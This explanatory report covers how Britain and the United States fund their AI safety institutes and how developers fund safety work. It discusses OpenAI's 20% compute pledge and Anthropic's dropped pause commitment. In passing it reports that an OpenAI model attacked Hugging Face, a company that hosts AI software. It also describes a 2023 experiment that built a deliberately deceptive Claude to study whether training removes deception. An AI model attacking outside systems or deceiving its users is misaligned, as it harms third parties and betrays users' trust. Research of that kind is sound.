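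Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a more practical argument at a House hearing in July 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he said the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" because people with the skills to test advanced models can easily earn more in private companies. He took for granted that government should do the testing. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish CAISI in law, appealed to the danger itself, citing OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

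The autumn 2026 renaming had less to do with the centre's work. In his September order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the president justified the new term as one that better "captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. But the order defined super intelligence as the technologies federal law already called AI, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out, and gave officials 60 days to develop a possible new definition.

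ExecutiveGov reported that existing regulations, contracts and grants did not have to change. The Pentagon said that renaming its AI office would not affect the office's programmes. Judging by the timing and wording, CAISI probably became CAISSI because of the same order. The centre's new name may mislead outsiders, since researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities.

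### What the security framing gains and loses

Critics of the security framing object that it leaves out bias and civil rights. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as others to receive a false high-risk label. Such bias does not threaten national security, so an institute that must justify its budget on security grounds has little reason to look for it in a frontier model that sorts job applications.

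The example also shows a limit of the criticism. COMPAS is a simple statistical tool, and Rost argues that requiring its maker to disclose how it works and giving defendants a right to contest its results would deal with most of the problem. Courts and equality regulators can do this without a laboratory that tests unreleased models, provided they have the money and the mandate. General-purpose models are harder to examine, so a regulator might still need the institute's help.

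Security also gives officials a reason to withhold results. Sometimes this is justified, because an account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would be useful to an attacker. But officials can also cite security to hide a result that merely embarrasses a minister or a company, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Accountability, in the definition Rost uses, requires that people can see what a body does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. People can't properly demand a justification or impose consequences if they can't see what the body does. Secrecy also weakens the public-good argument for the spending, since researchers cannot reuse a finding they never see. However, the American centre's decision to stop releasing reports in 2026 did not follow automatically from its security mission, since Lutnick's remit called for "unclassified evaluations".

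Defenders of the framing reply that it helped the institutes survive changes of government, and the American evidence for this is fairly good. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the institute and its testing work under another name. FedScoop reported that by the summer of 2026 the House science committee had unanimously advanced Obernolte's bill, and that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wanted more money for the centre than the bill provided.

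The evidence that the new framing helped is weaker in Britain. The institute survived the 2024 change of government under its original name, seven months before ministers dropped "Safety", so the new framing cannot explain its survival then. It may have helped in the Spending Review of June 2025. We can only guess whether either government would have closed its institute under the old name. The change of language probably did more good than harm in the United States, where a new president was undoing his predecessor's AI policy, but there is little evidence that Britain needed it. Neither government had to stop funding work on bias elsewhere to keep a security institute.

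### Why developers say they pay for safety

Anthropic's S-1, its stock-market prospectus, is a useful statement of a developer's reasons because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The company made it public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) had already reported on a draft. In that draft, Anthropic called reliable, trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and said it believed "that the market will reward it".

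Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same commercial argument the year before, telling Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is credible for failures that customers notice, since a bank whose AI agent deletes its records can take its business elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's customers can stop spending at any time, and that its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

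The same bank can also switch to a competitor's more capable model. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, so its belief that the market will reward safety is still a forecast.

Paying customers also can't be relied on to protect everyone else. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes Anthropic's plan to win corporate contracts through individuals who first use its Claude models on their own. Anthropic admits in the filing that nobody fully understands the effects on mental health and cognitive development, and that the risks may be especially serious for children. An employer buying Claude for its staff would see little of any such harm.

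Safety can also reduce a company's legal costs and protect its property. Anthropic told investors that people harmed by its models might sue, and that hostile states, criminals or its own employees might steal its data. A developer with careful tests and tight security can expect fewer such losses. This reason fails for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company without insurance would have to pay for its losses itself, which gives it more reason to avoid the ones it could survive.

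Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's draft S-1, against about 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. But the length of the warnings is weak evidence of motive, because listing a danger also helps a company defend itself against later claims that it hid something. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and inferred that it did so to look like a normal company.

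Anthropic refers 42 times in the filing to its "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Executives could cite this purpose to defend safety spending against investors who want higher profits. Anthropic's seven founders have little need to do so, because they jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes. The purpose protects safety spending much less if the founders change their minds, and the company told investors that it could not promise to achieve the purpose.

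The claim that safety attracts staff is less well documented. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. If other skilled researchers choose employers for the same reason, a safety team could partly pay for itself by making recruitment easier, but a few founders' careers are not much evidence of what most applicants want. This reason probably justifies interesting research better than routine monitoring.

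Anthropic's most ambitious argument is that a company has to build frontier AI in order to make it safe. Vox described a 2023 project in which the researcher Evan Hubinger was creating a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. That experiment requires a capable model and the freedom to retrain it. OpenAI argued similarly in its 2018 charter that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough and that the company had to be at the cutting edge itself. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* calls Anthropic's position a paradox, because more powerful AI is also more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways.

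The argument that companies must be at the frontier to do safety work is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. UK AISI tests unreleased models without building its own, so a company does not have to be at the frontier to run evaluations. Experiments on training need a capable model, though a slightly older one may often be good enough.

A company can use its aim of building at the frontier to justify a large safety budget, but not a safeguard that would make it lose its place there. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A developer that reasons this way could spend generously on safety research and still refuse a long pause that its own tests supported.

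## How governments fund and renew safety institutes

In October 2025 the British government published its planned budget for UK AISI up to March 2030. The British process gives an institute several years' notice of its funding, although this plan included no growth. In early December 2026 the American centre still had no full-year budget for the financial year that had begun on 1 October. Congress can raise the centre's budget every year but has kept it at $10 million for three years running.

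### Britain: one negotiation for several years

Before a spending review, each department tells the Treasury what it wants to spend and what it would cut if it received less. A new or large programme also needs a business case. The Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to show that there is a reason to act, that the chosen option is good value, that suppliers can provide what it needs, that the department can afford it and that someone can run it. Good value is the hardest of these for a safety institute to show, because nobody can measure the harm its tests prevent.

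The Treasury negotiates with all the departments at once and settles a total for each, which the department then divides among its programmes. The science department published its allocations four months after the June 2025 settlement. Parliament still votes the money year by year, but it almost always approves what the government asks for, so a programme's managers can treat funding for the later years as fairly safe.

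DSIT's plan cut the institute's cash budget by 9%, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million, and then held it there for three more years. In mid-2026 the institute was still quoting the £66 million figure from the year before the cut. The footnote about maintaining current operations describes the funding as "planned activity", which means the department intends to spend the money but can revise the plan. The footnote also leaves out any new kind of test, even though developers keep releasing models that need new tests.

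This funding may not be enough to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than the £66 million the institute had that year. At 3% inflation the cut is 19%, and the salaries of people who can test frontier models have probably been rising faster than that. The cut would matter less if the £66 million included one-off costs, such as setting up equipment.

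Most of the other organisations and programmes listed in the same DSIT plan did better than the institute. Seven of the eight receive more cash in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. Funding for the National Measurement System, which pays for the science behind accurate measurement in Britain, rises by 11%. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs speculative research, rises from £220 million to £400 million, and DSIT promised to look for chances to give it more. Only a life sciences budget shrinks, because a large health study will have finished recruiting volunteers.

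Lack of money is unlikely to explain the institute's flat budget. Its £240 million over four years is about 0.4% of the £55.4 billion DSIT allocated, and the department's total research budget grows faster than inflation. Raising the institute's £60 million a year in line with 2% inflation would have cost about £7 million over the four years. Officials may have thought the institute was large enough, or wanted to see more results before committing to growth.

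The settlement also protects the institute less than its four years of figures suggest. DSIT described the figures as a guide, and kept the right to move money between years and to reallocate it when a programme underspends. An institute that struggles to hire could therefore lose funding it hasn't spent quickly enough. After the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, ministers there will have to argue for it in the next spending review against a different set of rivals for funding. The government can also increase planned funding, as it did with the extra £120 million in October 2026.

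### The United States: a new decision every year

The American process starts with the president's budget request, which Congress is free to ignore. Congress then passes two kinds of law. An authorisation establishes a programme, sets its duties and often names a sum that Congress may later provide, but provides no money itself. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one fiscal year from 1 October to 30 September. Different committees write them. In the House, the Science Committee handles CAISI's authorisation and the Appropriations Committee handles its budget.

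If Congress has not passed its appropriations by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels for a few weeks or months. If it passes neither, funding lapses and the affected agencies stop their non-essential work, which is called a government shutdown.

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, $492 million more than the president had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. In January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking shutdown, the House approved the package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15.

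In the explanatory statement that negotiators published with the bill, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through CAISI. Taken alone, "up to" would let NIST give CAISI less than $10 million, but another rule in the same package forbids agencies from cutting a listed programme without the committees' approval. FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years.

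Only the House has a detailed proposal for fiscal 2027. Its Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 in May 2026, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget blogger fedbudgetguy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) would give NIST's main research account $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee put the same account at $1.25 billion for 2026, so the House bill would cut it by a fifth.

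Of that $1 billion, $274.6 million would go to local research projects that individual members of Congress had requested. NIST could not use this money for anything else, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculated that $725 million would remain for its own research and measurement programmes. The bill's paragraphs on NIST contain no separate sum for CAISI, but the House may still intend to fund it, since the 2026 figure was in an accompanying document. Even so, a smaller research account would make it harder for NIST to find extra money for the centre.

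By 30 November the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The Senate had therefore not committed to any funding figure for CAISI.

### The stopgap that expires on 11 December

Congress passed the current stopgap funding bill on 1 September 2026, by 370 votes to 48 in the House and 90 to 6 in the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026). It keeps agencies at roughly their existing funding from 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, until 11 December. At $10 million a year, the centre's share for those 72 days is about $2 million.

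Another stopgap was the most likely outcome when members of Congress returned from their Thanksgiving break. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said one appeared inevitable and reported that the White House had suggested running it until 31 March. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that in November Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, expected an extension into February or March. If Congress fails to act, some federal funding will lapse for the third time in 2026.

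The parties disagree about money for the war in Iran and about total defence and domestic spending, with no visible dispute over the size of the AI centre. They also disagree about timing, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted to postpone everything until then to give her party more influence over the final bills. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House committee, wanted to finish as many full-year bills as possible first. On 3 December, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

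A stopgap until 31 March would hold CAISSI at last year's rate for half the fiscal year. The centre could keep paying its staff but could not safely promise new posts. Congress can make exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies. In November the White House sent it a list of them that included $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes. An anomaly of even $20 million would triple the centre's budget, but someone in the negotiation would have to request it.

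### Bills to give the centre a basis in law

CAISI has received money for three years without an authorising law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the executive branch created it and that Congress has never formally established it. A commerce secretary can therefore change its purpose by announcement, and might be able to close it the same way.

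Obernolte, the Republican behind most of the House proposals, wants to prevent this. He argues in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that it would be unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", when CAISI had done much the same work under both presidents. Kratsios, the White House science director, supported the idea but wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards. A law could protect CAISI from closure and still give it a narrower job than its supporters want.

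The proposals would authorise very different sums. Only the appropriation and the stopgap in the table provide money.

| Measure | Sum for the centre | What it does | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Provides money for one year | Enacted |
| September 2026 stopgap | About $2 million, at the 2026 rate | Provides money until 11 December | Enacted |
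| American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 | $10 million, for 2027 only | Would authorise | Introduced in April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Would authorise | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Would authorise | Approved by the House Science Committee, June 2026 |

The $100 million figure comes from a summary of the draft by the office of Rep. Trahan, the Democrat who led it with Obernolte. The money would fund a larger role for the centre, which would also license the independent organisations that check developers' safety practices. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre could pay some technical experts above normal government limits. The sponsors had circulated the draft for comment but not formally introduced it, so even the authorisation was only a proposal.

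An authorisation can give a centre little security, as the smallest of the three proposals shows. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), NIST's duty to establish the centre is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it would not apply if Congress provided no money. The section would also expire six years after becoming law. The centre could not demand information from companies, and no government agency could use what they share with it to regulate them. Developers may find it easier to cooperate on those terms, but the centre would still depend on their goodwill.

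One provision in that bill would help with renewal by requiring the NIST director to send Congress a summary of the centre's budget, along with its goals and performance measures, within 90 days of each presidential budget. Appropriators could then compare this information with last year's results. At present, a member who wants to know whether $10 million is too little has to rely on testimony and press reports.

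H.R. 9363 advanced furthest of the bills, winning unanimous approval from the House Science Committee in June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the Republican chair, suggested that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but worried about undermining the bill's progress.

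The House Science Committee added to the centre's duties but kept the authorised sum at $20 million. The committee's official record shows that members passed amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and tracking progress towards AI systems that do AI research without human help. Adding duties without money can leave a programme worse off, because each unfunded duty competes with work the staff already do.

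In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced a bipartisan bill in February. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that an earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further. All these bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, unless members attach them to legislation that passes first.

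Their chances in the next Congress are probably better. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Cantwell is due to chair the Commerce Committee and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But they also report that Trahan may advance another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes to it. One dispute is over which state AI laws the federal law should override. If sponsors put the centre's authorisation in a bill that also addresses that question, the dispute could hold up a provision that both parties support.

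### The loss of two directors

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head.

The chain of command was unclear as well. Around the time of the April dismissal, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre jointly, according to CNA. In October the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally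 to a White House office.

A vacancy at the top probably weakens a small testing body, though the effect on testing is hard to measure from outside. Developers share unreleased models voluntarily, so the centre needs someone senior to win their trust and settle the terms. Candidates with better-paid offers elsewhere may hesitate to join without knowing who will lead the centre next year. The centre also needs someone to argue for its budget while Congress decides what to authorise, and Raman also has to run the rest of a $1.85 billion agency.

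Demand for the centre's work rose during the same months because the White House asked in a June order for early access to AI models. Some observers told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. However, funding that depends on one president's interest may not continue after he leaves office.

The bills would deal with the vacancy differently. The Great American AI Act draft would have the commerce secretary appoint a director. The American Leadership in AI Act would always have NIST's director or a chosen deputy head the centre, which would make the 2026 emergency arrangement permanent. The centre would at least have a formal head.

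### What makes a public programme last

UK AISI and the American centre have both lasted through a change of government without a founding statute, so an institute does not need a law to survive its early years. Two cases are too few to prove much more, but other programmes in the same American budget offer some evidence about what a law adds.

Congress authorised federal economic development grants in 1965, but this legal standing has not prevented attempts to end or cut them. President Trump requested no money for the grants for fiscal 2026. Congress provided $400 million, and in May the House committee proposed cutting this by more than a third, to $256.5 million, for 2027.

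The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which NIST also runs, has had stronger protection. It advises small and medium-sized manufacturers through a network of centres. The president's 2027 request would give it nothing, while the House bill keeps it at $175 million. In the 2026 agreement, Congress also forbade NIST to reduce the number of active centres and required at least 85% of the money to go directly to them. Members of Congress have a direct interest in centres that help factories in their own districts, whereas CAISSI has no local centres and the people it protects are unaware of its help.

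A law would still be worth having, because it would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, and would give staff and developers more reason to expect the centre to exist in five years. Supporters would do even better to ask appropriators to replace "up to $10 million" with "no less than $10 million". That would affect this year's funding, whereas a $100 million authorisation could remain unfunded indefinitely.

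Multi-year funding has a clearer effect. An institute with a four-year plan can hire permanent staff and begin research that takes two years to produce anything, while a centre on a ten-week stopgap can do this only by risking that the next vote won't renew its funding. One drawback is that a multi-year plan may set the budget at the wrong level, and Britain set its budget before the AI incidents of 2026. The United States could in principle adjust faster, since appropriators reconsider the sum every year, but they have not changed it so far.

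For a testing body that may spend months trying to fill a specialist post, the American rule on unspent money is better than the British one. NIST's research money in the 2027 House bill would "remain available until expended", so the agency would keep anything it had not spent by the end of September. In Britain, DSIT reserved the right to move unspent money elsewhere.

Pay may matter more than either the law or how long a budget lasts. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. Special hiring powers help the centre to offer more, but Congress limits them. NIST's power to hire critical technical experts expires after five years, and the American Leadership in AI Act would extend that to seven. Kratsios told the House that the aim should be to attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years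 of public service between other jobs. This approach is realistic about salaries, but the institute will always be losing experienced testers, so it needs written methods and a core of permanent staff who know how to use them.

Small agencies find it difficult to buy their own compute. The American Leadership in AI Act would direct the centre to draw on computing resources from industry, universities, nonprofits and other parts of government. But borrowing from the developers whose models it tests would give them another way to slow its work. Public research computing is a safer source. Congress provided $30 million in 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for researchers and students, and the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to put that programme into law. UK AISI is less vulnerable to delays by developers because it already has priority access to public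 computers.

Free tools give a safety institute outside allies who depend on its work, and the tools can outlast the institute. UK AISI's free testing software, for example, would still work if the institute closed, and other testers could maintain it. Test questions become outdated much faster, because a task that challenged the models of 2024 may be almost useless for evaluating those of 2026, so someone still has to fund new ones.

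Support from both parties has kept the American centre open but has not increased its budget. Babin, Obernolte and the senior Democrat on the Science Committee all favoured more than $20 million a year, but the centre kept receiving $10 million. The members who praise it mostly sit on the committee that writes authorisations. Appropriators work under a fixed total, which may shrink in 2027, so they have to cut something else to fund any increase. An authorisation provides no money itself, so a unanimous vote for one is weak evidence of how members would vote on funding.

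### Standing budgets, project grants and philanthropy

Grants work well for research with a clear end point, such as finding out whether a particular method detects deception in a model. The funder can choose among competing teams, pay for two years and stop if the work fails. Work that must be repeated for each new model, such as pre-release testing, is better suited to a standing budget, which also covers things no single project would fund, including secure rooms, security-cleared staff and long relationships with developers.

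An institute that depended on project grants would have to keep applying for new ones while testing current models. Its staff would be on short contracts, and it would probably choose topics that impress a grant panel over repeating last year's tests on this year's models, even though governments often need those repeat tests most. But a standing budget can keep paying for a team whose work has stopped being useful. A sensible mix would fund testing permanently, award most exploratory research funding by competition, and keep some money in reserve for emergencies.

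The local projects in the House's NIST bill are a poor form of project funding. They total $274.6 million, more than 27 times the centre's annual budget, but each has a named purpose and a sum that NIST can't redirect. The agency could not use any of the money to test a dangerous model that appeared halfway through the year.

Philanthropists can fill some of the gaps by paying for university research, training future testers and supporting independent evaluators. They can decide on grants in weeks. A large foundation could match CAISSI's $10 million. It could also fund work that a government finds politically awkward, such as research on a danger that ministers have played down.

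A foundation cannot give its researchers access to classified intelligence about how hostile states use AI, or order a company to fix the problems they find. CAISI and UK AISI cannot issue such orders either, but developers know that governments could give the institutes that power. Private donations to a public institute would also raise the question of whose priorities it serves, particularly if the donor owns shares in an AI company. And if a philanthropist pays for routine government testing, legislators may find it easier not to increase the public budget.

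## How AI developers fund safety work and keep or drop commitments

An AI developer's executives set its safety budget, usually together with the budgets of the teams that train and sell its models. They can change it within months without outside approval. Some developers have made public promises to limit this freedom, but two of the best-known promises were later changed or dropped.

### What safety teams compete for

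Compute is the scarcest resource. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI's leaders at the time reassessed each team's compute allocation every quarter, and that teams could request extra between reviews, which the company called "flex" compute. Gan reports from Anthropic's filing that the company told investors its compute is "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded supply. Chip time that researchers use to look for deception in a model therefore can't be used to serve customers or train the next model.

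Anthropic's prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" but gives no figure for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company said that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. It spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter, and at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went on something other than paying customers. If research took about 73%, safety compute cost around $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year, which is roughly ten times UK AISI's annual budget. This estimate excludes salaries and could be well off, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and the sample week may not be typical.

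Delaying a release can cost a developer more than the compute for its safety work. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, delaying it a month for extra tests would cost $280 million in sales, which is more than the estimated cost of a quarter's safety compute. A safety team may therefore have more trouble getting a release delayed to act on a test result than getting the test funded.

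Safety teams also compete for staff, since a researcher who can work out why a model misbehaves can often make it more capable too.

### Who decides, and what can bind them

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Bob McGrew, told the safety team when the company refused its requests for compute. Other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. These executives were also responsible for releasing products.

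A board has the legal power to overrule executives, but it may not be able to make its decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board.

At Anthropic, a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove the directors who will make up most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But on most shareholder votes, the seven founders' special share outweighs everyone else's. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row in the company that holds the special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share becomes worthless.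 Until then, public shareholders cannot make the founders keep spending on safety.

Companies can protect safety work by reserving compute for it, so that a team does not have to argue for chips every quarter. They can also create a named team, which gives the work a leader and makes cuts easier to notice.

A safety framework can set conditions on release or on training. A company that fails a release condition can still use the model internally and train its successor, so it loses sales but may keep its technical position. If it fails a training condition, it can lose both. Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that its safety measures could keep up. Such measures put a company at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than if it stopped training while competitors continued.

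### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control a future AI system smarter than all humans combined. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", which fixed the amount at its 2023 level. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fixed amount that starts at 20% of the total falls to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept the pledge in full while spending a small and shrinking share of its compute on the problem.

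Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

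OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both leaders had left. It moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other parts of the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage had worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman, which Sutskever had supported, while another said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever was apparently the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Having a named team protected the work much less than it seemed to, because so much depended on one person's standing with the chief executive.

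OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical methods for future ones. In a letter to US senators that summer, the company described its compute pledge as covering AI safety in general, which would include testing the next chatbot. The 2023 announcement had tied the compute to controlling superintelligence, so the broader description made the pledge much easier to keep.

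Critics concluded that OpenAI had never taken the pledge seriously, and Kahn wrote that the episode raised doubts about its other public commitments. The evidence shows that executives did not treat the compute as belonging to the team, though it doesn't settle what they intended in July 2023. A share of 1% or 2% in the first year might fit the loosest reading of the pledge, whose four years end in July 2027, but by the end of that first year OpenAI had closed the team that was supposed to use the rest.

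A better promise would have stated the type of chip and the number of hours the team would get on it each quarter, and committed OpenAI to publishing the amount used. A shortfall would then have been obvious by the end of 2023.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if a model was about to reach a new capability level before the required safeguards were ready. The pause would last until those safeguards were in place. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

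Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers its models pose.

Anthropic reasoned that if one company stopped alone, the world might be less safe because less careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic would also lose the access to frontier models that it considers necessary for safety research if it stopped. It has continued to support pauses in principle, and a few months later it argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. The Decoder describes this as a case for a verifiable pause,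 in which each developer can check that the others have stopped.

Critics say the change removed the only part of the policy that could have made Anthropic lose its position. Under the new condition, a developer pauses only if it has a clear lead, so two evenly matched developers would both continue even if they believed that their next models were dangerous. They could avoid this by each promising to pause if the other did, provided that each could verify what the other was doing. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, evenly matched firms can sometimes do this without government help.

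Developers have a good argument for removing promises they no longer expect to keep. Regulators and competitors can plan around a published policy, but they would have discovered a false promise only when they most needed it to be true. Anthropic changed its text openly and on a known date, which OpenAI did not do with its compute pledge. After the change, Anthropic still halted some higher-risk training for several weeks following security incidents in the summer of 2026. But the company now decides each time whether to pause, and does so under commercial pressure.

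The Risk Reports are a weaker constraint. The first, in February 2026, rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low. A later report raised that rating to low because the first had overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with models to help train them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the episode also shows that a self-assessment can prove little when the company overlooks a source of risk. Under either rating, a report does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

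### How large a share should safety get?

Several groups have proposed how much developers should devote to safety. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes American regulation to reduce the risk of human extinction. According to Gan's summary, the proposals include minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on which models a developer may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

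The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a policy for automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. If that research crossed a risk threshold, the policy would give developers incentives to move resources from the dangerous activities to safety research, or to serving customers and building applications. It would not set a permanent share of resources for safety research.

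| Proposal | What it applies to | Amount | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | 20% over four years | From the announcement |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | AI research and development budgets | At least one third | At all times |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A developer's compute | Separate minimums for safety research and customers | While regulators pace development |
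| Institute for Progress | Resources for risky automated AI research | No fixed share | After a risk threshold |

These percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. If a developer uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, its research, including safety, takes 55%. A third of that would be about 18% of all compute, more than three times the current safety share. Anthropic's 6% is also a share of research compute, so it is about a fifth of what Bengio and colleagues asked for, if compute is a fair guide to the whole budget.

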